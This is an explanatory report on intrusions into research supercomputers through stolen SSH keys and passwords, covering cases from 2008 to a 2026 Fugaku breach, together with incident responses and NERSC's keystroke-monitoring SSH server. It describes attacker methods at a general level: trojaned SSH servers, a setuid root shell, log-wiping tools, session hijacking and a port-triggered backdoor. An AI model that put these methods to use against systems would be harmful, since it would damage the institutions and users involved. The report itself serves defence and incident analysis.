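In late August 2008 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers were using stolen SSH keys to attack Linux systems. According to US-CERT's *Monthly Activity Summary* (2008), the attackers appeared to log in with a stolen key, become root through a flaw in the kernel and install a rootkit called Phalanx2. Scripts that came with the rootkit searched the machine for more SSH keys. The attackers received these keys and tried them on other machines at the same site and at other sites.

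Stakkato's trojaned SSH programs captured passwords only when users typed them, while Phalanx2 could collect every key stored on a machine at once, including those of people who hadn't logged in for months.

The attackers may have guessed some keys instead of stealing them. In *Active attacks using stolen SSH keys (UPDATED)*, Bambenek (2008) pointed to a flaw, made public a few months earlier, that had caused Debian Linux and related systems to generate guessable keys. He considered passphrases the biggest defense. He also passed on a simple test for the rootkit, which hid its directory from file listings but still let an administrator enter it by name.

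Tests like this work until the rootkit changes. In *Security update*, Wartel (2011) counted at least ten updates to Phalanx and said that attackers had used Phalanx2 against the academic community. He said that programs that search for known rootkits did very well against known versions, but less well against a rootkit that somebody maintained.

Red Hat, a Linux distributor, had a different SSH problem in the same month. An intruder on its systems had signed a small number of OpenSSH packages. Customers' machines check these signatures to verify that software comes from Red Hat, so an altered SSH program could in principle have reached them as an ordinary update. Red Hat released new packages as a precaution. US-CERT didn't connect this intrusion to the key thefts.

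### Titan, June to August 2011

At about 22:08 on 23 June 2011, an intruder became root on a login node of Titan, the University of Oslo's cluster. Less than ten minutes later the node was running a trojaned SSH program. The intruder did the same on a second login node that night, and on the cluster's master machine on 15 July.

*IRTF updated* (Nixon, 2011) lists a Norwegian incident with stolen SSH credentials, dated 9 August, which is almost certainly this one. The dwell time was therefore about 47 days, during which the program could record any password entered on the login nodes. Margrete Raaum, who managed the university's incident response team, had Titan disconnected from the internet as soon as she learned of the attack. Her team then spent a few days piecing together logs from the previous weeks, according to *A High Performance Computing Cluster under Attack* (McLaughlin, Cram and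 Gogan, 2015), a teaching case about the incident.

Nixon heard of it through an instant message about a closed network in Norway, followed by an email from someone who thought they might have found a modified SSH server. He ran a copy of the server in an isolated environment and watched what it did. He found what looked like a secret root password, tried it on Titan's login node, and got in.

Nixon had more difficulty establishing how the intruder had become root. He noticed that just as the intruder began to act as root, the system had recorded a change to ping, a network-testing program that runs with root's powers, yet the program was intact. He realized that a popular attack on a flaw from 2010 leaves this trace, because it creates a second name for ping without altering its contents. Titan turned out to have the flaw, and Nixon called his explanation "a good guess".

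The intruder had tampered with the system logs, but investigators combined what remained with network connection records and found the likely source, the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility. That facility was in worse shape than Titan, with trojaned SSH programs on many machines in its department and other compromised machines at the site of its experiment. Nixon and the facility's staff eventually found compromised systems at three or four large astrophysics sites around the world, then lost the trail.

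### Eleven incidents out of twelve

Nixon's September 2011 list covers twelve incidents that EGI and its predecessor had handled. Attackers used, or probably used, stolen SSH credentials in seven of them and guessed passwords in four. The twelfth involved a badly configured web server. The list is short, but it gives some support to his later estimate that 90% of incidents began with stolen or weak SSH credentials. Wartel similarly said in 2011 that the vast majority of Linux incidents at CERN resulted from accounts compromised at other sites.

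A stolen key is particularly hard to deal with because no central authority can cancel it. The user or an administrator has to remove the matching public key from every server that accepts it, and the user may not remember them all. Sharma and Krous add that attackers put their own public keys in victims' accounts. Changing the password doesn't keep these attackers out.

Centers could have limited the damage by patching the flaws that turned an ordinary account into root, but EGI had little power over its members. *Operational Security in EGI* (Nixon, 2012) describes a federation spread over 58 jurisdictions, with sites ranging from national facilities to underfunded departmental systems. EGI could suspend a site that broke the rules but couldn't make sites adopt two-factor login. When a serious flaw appeared, it used to issue a warning, monitor patching for a while, and move on. Vulnerable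 machines then reappeared, some because they had been down for maintenance while others were patched, so EGI switched to checking continuously.

Some sites noticed an intruder only when the trojaned program broke something. OSG's *AHM 2012 Security* (2012), a talk at a meeting of the American research network Open Science Grid, describes an attack on ten systems that was discovered because a scheduled job stopped working after the intruder replaced SSH. Staff thought the original intrusions had happened 15 months earlier. At another site, the first sign was that ordinary users couldn't log in.

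The method also worked outside research computing. In August 2011, the administrators of kernel.org, which distributes Linux source code, found a trojan on their servers and changes to SSH files. According to a message published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, the break-in occurred on or before 12 August, more than two weeks before they discovered it.

In *Compromised clusters used for bitcoin mining*, Nixon (2011) asked other responders on 2 August for help with break-ins at several academic sites in at least two countries. The intruders had followed what he called the "well-known cycle", but they were also trying to put the clusters to a new use, mining Bitcoin. Specialized chips did not yet dominate mining.

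### Berkeley Lab and the hijacked session

Sharma and Krous use one theft to show how little any single record reveals. A network monitor raised an alarm because a machine had downloaded source code from an unofficial site, but the alarm didn't show who was responsible. Records of network connections showed an SSH connection at about the same time, but not whether the login had succeeded. The system log supplied a username and showed that this user had never logged in from that address before. Investigators confirmed the compromise only when they searched the machine's disk and found a file that a known attack leaves behind, and then a trojaned SSH server that was storing passwords.

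Berkeley Lab had spent three years moving about 1,000 users to one-time passwords, which a thief can't reuse after the user logs in. But in October 2010 an intruder compromised a cluster that required these passwords and installed a trojaned SSH server on it.

The logs contained a long-running SSH connection from a machine at an American university, which a legitimate user had opened with a valid one-time password. The investigators then checked the university's records and found that somebody had downloaded a program for typing commands into another user's open session. The intruder needed root on the university's machine but didn't need a one-time password, because the user had already logged in to Berkeley. Only the user could see the result of a command, and Sharma and Krous doubted that a user would recognize it as an attack.

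The program was about 70 lines long. The attacker claimed in its comments to have written it, but a web search showed that the code had been public since February 2000. According to Wartel, recent versions of Phalanx had a similar tool built in, which would work no matter how strict the login requirements were. Sharma and Krous had no good defense because the theft took place on a machine outside the laboratory's control, but they recommended closing idle sessions to give an intruder less time.

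### How NERSC altered its own SSH server

NERSC, the computing center at Berkeley Lab, assumed that attackers would obtain its users' credentials. *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment* (Mellander and Campbell, 2011) lists this assumption among the center's principles, along with having no firewall in front of the large machines. The center therefore had to recognize intruders by what they did after logging in.

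Before SSH, users connected through programs such as telnet, which sent everything unencrypted, so an intrusion detection system could read their commands as they crossed the network. SSH kept eavesdroppers from stealing passwords in transit, but it also hid the commands from NERSC's detection system, Bro (now called Zeek). Campbell and Lant didn't want to give up SSH, so they altered the SSH server, which accepts logins on NERSC's machines and has to decrypt the traffic anyway.

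When a user logs in, the altered server reports her username, where she is connecting from and how she proved her identity. It then sends a copy of each line she types, along with the machine's response, over a separate encrypted connection to an analysis machine, where Bro compares them with NERSC's rules. Some lines, such as the command that turns off the command history, set off an alarm on their own because legitimate users almost never type them. Others set off an alarm only in combination.

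All the rules are on the analysis machine, so staff can add one without changing the SSH server, which every user depends on. The records are stored there too, so an intruder who becomes root on a login node and deletes the logs cannot reach them. If the analysis machine fails, the SSH server discards the data and users can keep working.

One large compilation can produce thousands of lines of output, so the server stops copying output after 15 lines or 64 kilobytes and starts again when the user types something. It also stops copying file transfers that look like binary data. Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* reports a slowdown of about 0.6% on a set of typical commands. By 2011 the system covered about 350 machines and 52,000 logins a day.

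### What it caught and what it missed

In March 2009, two intruders logged in to NERSC with a stolen account and typed messages to each other in a shared session. The ordinary accounting records showed a user editing and compiling programs, which is normal activity at NERSC. The intrusion detection system Bro raised an alarm when the intruders turned off the command history, and again when they opened the source code of a known attack tool in an editor.

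NERSC's staff could read the intruders' whole conversation. The intruders found a list of more than 9,000 neighboring machines, and one said he would smoke a cigarette before trying to hack them. They created a key without a passphrase to move between machines that shared a home directory. They also turned on hashing for known_hosts, in this case to hide where they had been. They looked for a common intrusion detection program on the machine and argued about how to avoid leaving traces. They logged in to 19 systems but never became root.

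Campbell credits the altered server with revealing about three dozen stolen accounts between 2009 and 2011. He points out that he has no control group, so nobody knows how many of these accounts NERSC would have found by other means, although the accounting records from March 2009 suggest that it would have missed some. The number of intruders the system failed to notice is also unknown.

The first version missed attackers who asked SSH to run a command shell directly instead of opening a normal terminal session. Attackers were already doing this, and it also kept them out of some system logs. Campbell and Lant fixed this in the second version, which also recorded key fingerprints, short codes that identify keys. With the fingerprints, NERSC could watch for keys that other sites had reported stolen and check whether a user with a compromised account had really replaced her key.

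In 2011 the system still couldn't read what users typed in graphical terminal windows, or the contents of other traffic sent through an SSH connection. It couldn't detect the hijacking of an open session, as happened at Berkeley Lab, though it did record the commands the hijacker typed. Its rules were written to flag hostile behavior, so an intruder who only read or copied files that the account's owner might also open had a good chance of going unnoticed.

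NERSC later added two-factor authentication alongside its existing monitoring. In a talk about these efforts, Singer (2016), who had moved to Berkeley Lab after the San Diego break-in, said that routine attacks "remain surprisingly effective over time".

### The cost in privacy

Campbell acknowledges that NERSC's altered server differs little in principle from the trojaned ones that intruders install. NERSC tells its users that it records most of their keystrokes and whatever its systems display on their screens, and that the records may include passwords. If a user connects from NERSC to another institution, NERSC records that session too, so its logs can contain the other institution's passwords and data.

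Each center can choose whether to use a filter that discards whatever a user types after "Password:" or "Passphrase:", but the filter misses passwords that follow a different prompt. Campbell thought that recorded passwords could be very useful in a criminal investigation, but that a log full of them was a huge risk in itself. NERSC sends the data only in encrypted form and gives very few people access to it.

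Staff also used old keystroke records to track down technical problems, and Campbell suggested using the data for research. He could see from one month's figures that some people were browsing the web through NERSC, which he thought might be a way around their own institutions' bans on social networking sites. A center with such a system can learn a lot about its users that has little to do with stolen credentials.

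NERSC was open about the monitoring from the start, announcing it by email and at user meetings and letting each of its major groups help design it and review the code. It also advises users not to connect to other institutions through its systems. Following this advice keeps users' other passwords out of NERSC's logs and out of reach of any intruder who has replaced the SSH program on a NERSC machine.

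## What happened to Europe's supercomputers in May 2020?

In one week of May 2020, computing centers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut off access to about a dozen supercomputers. Intruders had been moving from center to center with stolen SSH credentials, much as Stakkato did sixteen years earlier. Users of ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, waited ten days to regain access, and users of the machines near Munich waited more than two weeks.

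The University of Freiburg's cluster NEMO had suffered seven attacks, the first on 9 January, according to a BleepingComputer article that The Cyber Post republished. The article relied on Patrick Beuth, a journalist at Der Spiegel, who had learned of emails to the cluster's users. If the January date is right, the first known break-in came about four months before the first public shutdown.

### The week of the shutdowns

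On Monday 11 May, the University of Edinburgh disabled logins to ARCHER, a Cray machine with 118,080 processor cores, because of what it called a "security exploitation" of the login nodes. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020) reported that running and queued jobs would continue, but users could not submit new ones. The same day, bwHPC, which coordinates academic computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced in *IT security incident* that five systems were unavailable, including Hawk, the Stuttgart center's flagship, which had opened in February.

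More centers followed between Wednesday and Saturday.

| Announced | Center | Systems closed to users | What the operator said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | University of Edinburgh | ARCHER | Someone had exploited the login nodes |
| 11 May | bwHPC, Baden-Württemberg | bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II (Karlsruhe), JUSTUS (Ulm), BinAC (Tübingen), Hawk (Stuttgart) | "IT security incident" |
| 13 May | University of Bath | Balena | Some evidence of unauthorized access |
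| 14 May | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich | All HPC systems | Someone had entered the systems and manipulated them |
| 14 May | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | JURECA, JUDAC, JUWELS | "IT security incident" |
| 14 May | Technical University of Dresden | Taurus | "Security issue" |
| 16 May | CSCS, the Swiss national center | Outside access to its supercomputers | "Illegal access to the centre" |

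Edinburgh, Bath, LRZ and CSCS confirmed intrusions. The statements from bwHPC, Jülich and Dresden could mean either that an intruder got in or that the centers closed as a precaution, although Beuth counted at least nine German supercomputers as affected.

The evidence for an intrusion in Barcelona is weaker. On 13 May the German blogger Felix von Leitner wrote that colleagues in Poland had told him a supercomputer in Barcelona had shut down too. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* (2020) treated this as a rumor. Two days later Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* listed an unnamed facility in Barcelona among the affected institutions without that qualification. None of these reports quotes a Spanish operator. Someone in Spain uploaded a copy of the intruders' software to VirusTotal, a public service that scans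 files for malware. This is consistent with a Spanish victim, but anyone who obtains a file can upload it.

### What EGI's responders found

The closed centers published almost no technical details, so the press got most of its information about the attack method from the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of EGI, a federation of research data centers. On Friday 15 May, the team described two incidents that it said might or might not be related.

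In both cases, the intruders logged in from the University of Krakow in Poland, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the China Science and Technology Network. These networks had also been compromised, so their addresses don't show where the intruders were.

The intruders used some of the captured machines to mine Monero and others to relay the miners' traffic to the server that coordinated the mining. Other machines ran general-purpose relays or SSH tunnels, which carry other traffic inside an SSH connection, as SecurityWeek reported from EGI's findings. Relays are useful on a cluster because compute nodes often have no direct route to the internet. They also make mining harder to recognize, since an administrator who inspects a mining node may see connections only to another academic machine. In one case the mining ran only at night, most likely because fewer people would be watching.

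The Cyber Post and Infosecurity Magazine described both incidents as mining attacks. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), published the day after EGI's report, linked the mining server only to the first incident. It linked the second to two programs that helped the intruder keep root access and erase traces of the intrusion.

Later evidence supports that separation. In *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, a white paper from the Slovak security company ESET, Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021) matched EGI's two incidents to two campaigns against the HPC community. One focused on mining. The other was the most widespread, but investigators identified no payload, the program that carries out an intruder's purpose. EGI's reference numbers for the incidents look like dates, which would date the mining incident to 21 April and the other to 12 May, the day after ARCHER closed.

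Cado Security thought the same people were behind both incidents, for two reasons. First, a machine at Krakow appeared in both. Second, the mining server had an unusual digital certificate, the file a server uses to identify itself, and Cado found the same certificate on eight other servers. One was the machine on the China Science and Technology Network that had also appeared in both incidents, and another belonged to a supercomputing cluster at an American university.

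The Krakow machine is weak evidence because two unconnected intruders can use the same badly protected computer. The certificate is better evidence because it suggests that whoever ran the mining server had also set up software on the Chinese machine, but it doesn't rule out a second intruder there. Léveillé and Sanmillan wrote that the campaigns differed in their tools and level of skill, and that after many months of investigation nobody could say whether the overlap in addresses was a coincidence.

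### The two programs from the second incident

The first program opened a command line with root privileges for anyone who ran it. Unix lets an administrator mark a program so that it runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, and the intruder had marked a tiny program owned by root. This required root access only once. Afterward, the intruder could log in through any ordinary stolen account and become root again, even if the center had since patched the flaw first used to gain root access.

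The second program removed the intruder's traces from several log files. Tillmann Werner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, published rules for detecting both programs. Robert Helling, a physicist in Munich, analyzed them after the attacks reached his institution. ZDNet reported that the infected cluster was at the physics faculty of the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, while Cado Security said Helling worked at LRZ and had reported a compromise there.

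Werner noticed that the intruder compiled the programs separately on each victim's machine, which made checksums an unreliable way to find them. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and administrators often search for malware by comparing checksums with a published list. Copies of the same program compiled on different machines can have different checksums. British centers warned each other about this when they circulated checksums for the two files on 13 May. Davenport, the incident commander at the University of Bath, told his team to ignore the checksums and look for the file itself, because nobody could have a legitimate reason to own a hidden program with root privileges and a name that suggested fonts.

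The checksum for the log cleaner in the British warning matches one in Cado Security's list of samples, so at least one British break-in involved the toolset from EGI's second incident, for which no payload is known.

How the intruder first became root is much less certain. Press reports named a Linux flaw, CVE-2019-15666. ZDNet attributed this to Chris Doman of Cado Security, who said the attackers appeared to have used it. Cado's own article mentions the flaw only when quoting an anonymous comment on the website Slashdot, whose writer claimed to work in British HPC and said the intruders were "possibly" using it. Six years later Davenport said the unclassified community still didn't know what the hack was. He suspected a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. At Freiburg the intruder may not have needed a flaw to become root, because the emails to users said the stolen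 account already had root privileges.

### Twelve days at Bath

Davenport's slides describe the University of Bath's response in unusual detail. Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, was the university's academic lead for high-performance computing. Its cluster, Balena, had about 3,000 cores and 400 users, half of them students. There were no IT staff on campus because of the pandemic, and the university had no plan for a security incident on the cluster.

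According to Davenport, the warning went from Jülich to the German branch of Cray, the company that had built ARCHER, then to Cray's British branch and from there to ARCHER. This fits Edinburgh's account in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), which says that Cray and its parent company HPE raised the alarm after finding traces of an exploit that another site had warned them about. Jülich seems to have known enough to warn Cray by 11 May, three days before it announced its own shutdown.

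At 23:23 that night Bath's HPC manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about "issues with ARCHER" to the system administrator. He had received it only because he was on the mailing list for Britain's regional supercomputers. Davenport thought the subject line was weak. Three members of staff did not start working on the problem together until 13:36 the next day, when they asked Davenport to take charge.

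By 16:16 on 12 May they had found an account that someone could use to reach Balena from elsewhere, and had notified the CSIRT for British higher education. The administrator saw no sign of root access, but wanted to block outgoing connections so that nobody could use Balena to attack other centers. Davenport authorized the block three minutes after hearing of it.

The next morning the administrator discovered that the university's mail system was marking all the emails about the incident as spam. At 14:40 he concluded that an intruder had compromised Balena after all, and at 15:27 he told users that it was offline. Another center's description of the two malicious files arrived just before midnight. Until then, Bath's staff had been investigating without knowing what the intruder had left behind.

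Davenport then had to decide how many people should change their passwords. Bath used a single password for almost everything, so a password typed on Balena would also open a student's email and the university's learning system. Standard practice, he notes, would have been to make all 25,000 users of the university's systems change theirs. But the university's first online exams were due to start on Monday 18 May, and a mass reset the weekend before could have locked students out. He limited the change to people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May, when he thought an intruder could have been recording passwords. The deputy director of IT told him "it's your call". Davenport heard from one user who had trouble.

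The reasoning was sound for Balena, because a trojaned login program there could capture only what people typed into it. But the intruders had also reached the university's general Linux service, and its other users were left alone because the IT security manager believed the service was safe if it was up to date. If the intruders did have an unpatched flaw to exploit, being up to date would not have stopped them. Davenport also concedes that his team should have been clearer about which users were affected.

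The technical press reported the attack on the evening of 16 May. On 19 May the university's pro-vice-chancellor for research, who had heard a rumor, asked Davenport what was going on. Davenport replied that there was strong evidence the attack had reached Germany before Britain, and that it had probably entered Britain through ARCHER. The intruders had done preparatory work on Balena, but he had no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. News of the incident had not gone beyond the director of IT, and the vice-chancellor was "pretty angry".

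The administrator spent days trying to rebuild Balena with a newer release of its operating system. The company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation, and the file system, which came from another supplier, caused difficulties. On 20 May the team decided to update the old release instead. Nobody knew which flaw the intruders had used, so they couldn't tell whether the newer release would be safer. That flaw may still have been present when Balena reopened at 15:19 on 22 May, almost exactly nine days after it closed.

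Davenport criticizes the other centers most harshly, saying that those that ran regional machines shared information only on their own mailing list. Bath saw this information because its manager was on the list, but universities without such a connection were much worse off.

### New passwords and keys for everyone

ARCHER returned to service on 21 May. Before then, according to Simpson and colleagues, its staff reset every user's password and SSH key and changed the administrators' credentials. Staff also restored the local file systems to their state before the intrusion, searched the shared file systems for malicious files, and added protection and monitoring. Users now needed both a password and a key to log in.

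The reset shifted some of the work onto users and the help desk. Routine account requests that users handled through ARCHER's website rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, then fell to 1,633 in June. Use of the machine's capacity fell only from 83% in April to 80% in May, either because queued jobs kept running during the closure or because the figure excludes ARCHER's downtime. The larger loss for researchers was that they couldn't access their results or start new work.

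EPCC, the Edinburgh center that runs ARCHER, later finished its inquiry into the causes. In the next quarterly report, Simpson, Beech-Brandt and colleagues (2020) said that the center had tightened security across the service, but they named neither the flaw nor the first stolen account.

LRZ was slower to reopen. Its machines went on running jobs after 14 May, but on 1 June users still couldn't reach them over the network. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said in *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview on the center's website, that logins would return within days. At first, users would be able to log in only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when staff could watch more closely. Every user would need a new password and new keys. The center would then have to reinstall its machines step by step. Five of its staff were also helping the Bavarian police and prosecutors with a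 criminal investigation.

Some centers invalidated users' keys without having found an intruder. Repeated checks of the Flemish clusters had turned up nothing abnormal, but VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) told users that all keys uploaded before that date would stop working a week later. This was a reasonable precaution, because a center can't tell from a public key whether the matching private key has a passphrase or which machines hold copies of it.

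### Kobalos

In January 2021, ESET described a third set of intrusions into HPC systems, which had begun before the other two. The intruders used a backdoor, a program that gives hidden access to a machine. ESET named it Kobalos, after a small, mischievous creature in Greek mythology, because its code is only about 25 kilobytes and full of tricks.

On many victims' machines, the backdoor was part of an altered SSH server. The server worked normally unless a connection came from a particular port on the caller's machine. The caller then had to present a private key and a password, after which they could read and change files and run commands. The intruders could also use any infected machine as a control server for the others, or pass their own traffic through a chain of victims so that each victim's logs showed only a connection to another victim.

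Most of the infected machines that ESET investigated also had a trojaned SSH program that saved usernames, passwords and destinations in an encrypted file. Léveillé and Sanmillan think this may be how Kobalos spread, and why so many of its victims were academic. They didn't know how the intruders had first gained root access. Some of the machines ran old or unpatched software, so the two researchers thought the intruders were more likely to have used a known flaw than a previously unknown one.

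ESET scanned the internet for servers that reacted to the backdoor's special kind of connection. It found only tens of compromised machines, whereas Ebury, an earlier family of SSH malware, had infected tens of thousands. The victims included HPC systems, university servers, a large Asian internet provider and a North American maker of security software. Their small number and prominence suggest that the intruders chose their targets. Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers* explained that administrators can look for the backdoor in network traffic, because its connections lack the greeting that normally opens every SSH connection.

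ESET did not link Kobalos to the shutdowns of May 2020 and called the other incidents "perhaps unrelated". CERN's security team told ESET that Kobalos was in use before those incidents, with the earliest confirmed case in late 2019. The only known connection is that some of the same internet addresses appear in all three campaigns. Kobalos did not mine cryptocurrency, and ESET couldn't tell what its operators wanted.

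### Did the intruders want coins or research?

Mining became the standard explanation within a day of EGI's report. ZDNet opened its article by stating that miners had infected supercomputers across Europe, although it acknowledged that none of the closed centers had published any details. Jake Moore of ESET told Infosecurity Magazine that outsiders seemed to have infected supercomputers with miners remotely for the first time. But Nixon had already asked for help in 2011 with intruders mining Bitcoin on academic clusters.

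EGI had good evidence of mining in the first incident, since it had found the mining software and the server to which the software reported. That evidence does not extend to the centers that made the headlines. The University of Edinburgh called the mining reports incorrect, and The Block amended its article accordingly. Kranzlmüller of LRZ said that nobody had proved the mining hypothesis and that his staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. The matching checksum is also evidence against mining, because it links a British break-in to the campaign in which investigators found no payload.

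The rival explanation was that a foreign state wanted research on the coronavirus. Vumetric's *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER hit with SSH-nixing cyber attack* (2020) relayed that The Register's sources considered ARCHER an obvious target because biologists and epidemiologists used it. The FBI had warned about espionage against research centers that same week, and the intruders logged in from three networks, two of them Chinese. The Slashdot commenter invited readers to conclude that a foreign state was responsible.

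None of this is evidence about the intruders. The sources were speculating from the kind of work ARCHER did, the FBI's warning concerned other attacks, and the Chinese networks were victims too, like the Polish one. Kranzlmüller knew of no evidence of Chinese involvement. He also doubted that Covid research was the target, because LRZ had no major projects on it when the first attacks took place at the start of the year. He added that outsiders would have found the data hard to use and that the scientists were going to publish their results anyway.

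His argument about dates is a strong one against a hunt for Covid research, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of espionage. LRZ also watched for unusually large data transfers, which would reveal someone copying a whole simulation but could miss the theft of passwords, keys or a few documents. Edinburgh said it had found no evidence that the intrusion had affected research or personal data, but this isn't conclusive because the intruders had a tool for deleting their traces. According to Léveillé and Sanmillan, most of the HPC victims were also poorly prepared to reconstruct what had happened on their systems.

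Cado Security reasoned that if EGI was right about the mining, the intruders were more likely to be criminals than spies. That reasoning applies to the first incident, but it applies to the second only if the same people were behind both. Davenport and some of his colleagues suspected instead that the mining might be camouflage for something else. Their suspicion also assumes that the same people were behind both incidents, because there was no known mining at ARCHER or Bath.

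The intruders may have lost their access before they could use it, which would explain why Bath saw only preparations. This is less plausible for Freiburg, where they had been returning since January. The only aim supported by public evidence at ARCHER, Bath and LRZ is access to more machines.

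## How was Japan's Fugaku supercomputer breached in November 2026?

Between 10 and 13 November 2026, an intruder used Fugaku's public status page to reach the internal network that staff use to run the machine. The intruder collected 430 private keys from users' home directories and tried some of them on systems elsewhere. RIKEN stopped Fugaku on 14 November, and it was still down when RIKEN reported to the education ministry on 3 December.

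As far as RIKEN has explained, the intruder stole SSH credentials after getting into Fugaku, unlike the attackers in the European intrusions of 2020, who used stolen SSH credentials to get in.

RIKEN published reports on the breach on 16 and 20 November, followed by a December paper for the ministry committee that plans HPCI, a network of shared supercomputers and storage at Japanese universities and research institutes. The paper changed the explanation of how the intruder got in, so news stories from November may give a cause that RIKEN has since corrected.

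### From the status page to the management servers

RIKEN developed Fugaku with the computer maker Fujitsu and runs it in Kobe. It can perform about 442 quadrillion calculations a second, and universities and companies across Japan use it. An outside contractor maintains the systems that operate it.

The status page was a dashboard that anyone on the internet could open. Such a page gets its figures from the machines that run the cluster, so its server usually has some connection to the internal network. RIKEN has not described the connection at Fugaku, saying only that the intruder used the page to enter the operations network and misused several servers there. GameBusiness.jp reported that investigators found scripts the intruder had added or changed on some of these servers.

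The intruder bypassed what the NIST guide calls the access zone, where researchers log in, and arrived in or near the management zone, a much better position for an attacker than an ordinary user's account. On 14 November, RIKEN told the education ministry that someone had taken a key that gave administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. The education minister, Yoshihiro Seki, disclosed this at a press conference three days later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026).

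The intruder probably used the administrator key to collect files from many users' home directories. RIKEN hasn't confirmed this or said where the intruder found the key.

### Settings instead of a software flaw

In its first report, RIKEN said it was still investigating the method. But the first remedy it listed was to deal with "the exploited software vulnerability", so 日本時事新聞 reasonably concluded that RIKEN suspected a flaw in an unnamed program. The report of 20 November added nothing on this point. In the December paper, RIKEN ruled out a software vulnerability and said the intruder had exploited a combination of several individual settings.

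A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program. Its maker can send every customer a patch, and administrators elsewhere can check whether they run the affected version. A setting is chosen locally, and a program with a bad setting is still working as designed. GameBusiness.jp said that installing patches would therefore not have kept the intruder out. This is the site's interpretation of RIKEN's paper, but it follows if RIKEN's description is right.

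Dangerous combinations of settings are also hard to find in advance. RIKEN hasn't published the ones at Fugaku, so this example is invented. One administrator lets the server behind a public page fetch data from an internal machine, and another configures that machine to trust every connection from inside the network. Both have a sensible reason, and a reviewer who checks the settings one at a time may approve both. Together, though, the settings let anyone who takes over the public server get into the internal machine. A scanner that looks for outdated software would miss the problem.

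Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, had raised this kind of problem while RIKEN was still publicly attributing the breach to a software flaw. Because the intruder had reached several servers, he asked whether RIKEN had properly separated its critical internal systems from those open to the internet and restricted access rights well enough, according to 凤凰网, which cited Nikkei Asia. His questions fit the December explanation better than RIKEN's first list of remedies did.

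Seki said he wanted to apply the lessons of the case to HPCI and other research facilities across the country. Other centers can't check for the same combination until RIKEN tells them what it was. RIKEN may have told them privately, and it has good reason not to publish the details while it is rebuilding its servers.

Some of the exposure came from RIKEN's efforts to make Fugaku more useful by opening it to outside researchers, for example by supporting data exchange over networks. Nikkei Asia also raised the question of money. Operating Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen ($87.8 million) in the 2026 financial year, of which about 13 billion goes to electricity, other utilities and other operating expenses. RIKEN acknowledged that its security spending, which is part of the operating costs, was small beside these items. That comparison alone is weak evidence that RIKEN spent too little, because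 the electricity bill for such a machine would be far larger than almost any security budget. There is also no evidence that a larger budget would have led someone to notice the settings.

### Two days from confirmation to the users' email

RIKEN published an unusually exact record of its response. The times below come from 日本時事新聞, which took them from the first report.

| Time (Japan) | What RIKEN did | Time since confirmation |
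|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Noticed suspicious traffic and began to investigate with its contractor | |
| 13 November, 16:33 | Confirmed the breach | |
| 13 November, 20:59 | Told the education ministry | 4 h 26 min |
| 13 November, 22:07 | Isolated the system used for entry | 5 h 34 min |
| 14 November, 04:30 | Suspended Fugaku and blocked outside access | 11 h 57 min |
| 14 November, 20:20 | Replaced the administrators' keys | 27 h 47 min |
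| 15 November, 10:51 | Told the organizations involved in HPCI | 42 h 18 min |
| 15 November, 16:18 | Emailed users, stopped all jobs and disabled all users' login keys | 47 h 45 min |
| 16 November, 17:55 | Reported to the Personal Information Protection Commission | 73 h 22 min |

The dwell time was about two days if the first entry was on 10 November. That is much shorter than the 47 days at Titan in 2011, where the intruder recorded passwords throughout. The Fugaku intruder needed less time because the keys were already stored in users' home directories.

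Some early news reports date the intrusion to 12 November because the summary of RIKEN's first report mentions unauthorized access on that day. The report's findings date the intrusion from 10 to 13 November, so the intruder was still active after staff had noticed the traffic.

RIKEN isolated the entry system five and a half hours after confirming the breach and more than an hour after informing the ministry. Different people may have handled the two tasks, so informing the ministry did not necessarily delay the isolation. It is unclear exactly what staff isolated, because Seki said the ministry learned only on 15 November that RIKEN had identified the web page as the entrance. Staff may have first cut off a server further inside and traced the route back to the page later, or the ministry may have heard late. In the first case, the page could have stayed open to the intruder until RIKEN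 blocked all outside access at 04:30 on 14 November.

Researchers' programs kept running after RIKEN closed Fugaku to outside access. Almost 36 hours later, when RIKEN wrote to users, it canceled all running and waiting jobs. The delay gave legitimate jobs more time to finish, but it would have done the same for any job the intruder had left behind. RIKEN has not reported finding any such job.

The slowest part of the response was warning users. The copied keys could still be used at other institutions after Fugaku was shut down, but users didn't know to disable them until nearly two days after RIKEN confirmed the breach. RIKEN hasn't said when it discovered that the keys had been stolen, so it may not have been able to give a precise warning much earlier. But it could have sent a general warning on 14 November, when it already knew that an administrator's key had been taken, which meant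 any file on the machine might have been compromised.

The email went out on a Sunday afternoon. Users began describing it on X the same day, writing that someone had read files in the home directories and might have taken private keys. According to Xinhua, RIKEN confirmed on Monday that the email was real, but it was still investigating whether information had leaked. In its first public report, also dated Monday, RIKEN confirmed the main points of the posts.

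### Names, addresses and what else RIKEN holds

The intruder also reached the system that stores users' registration data. RIKEN first estimated that up to 4,597 people might be affected, 4,222 of them users of Fugaku and 375 users of Rikyu, its new supercomputer for AI in science. RIKEN listed the potentially affected data as names and email addresses for both groups, and user IDs for Fugaku users.

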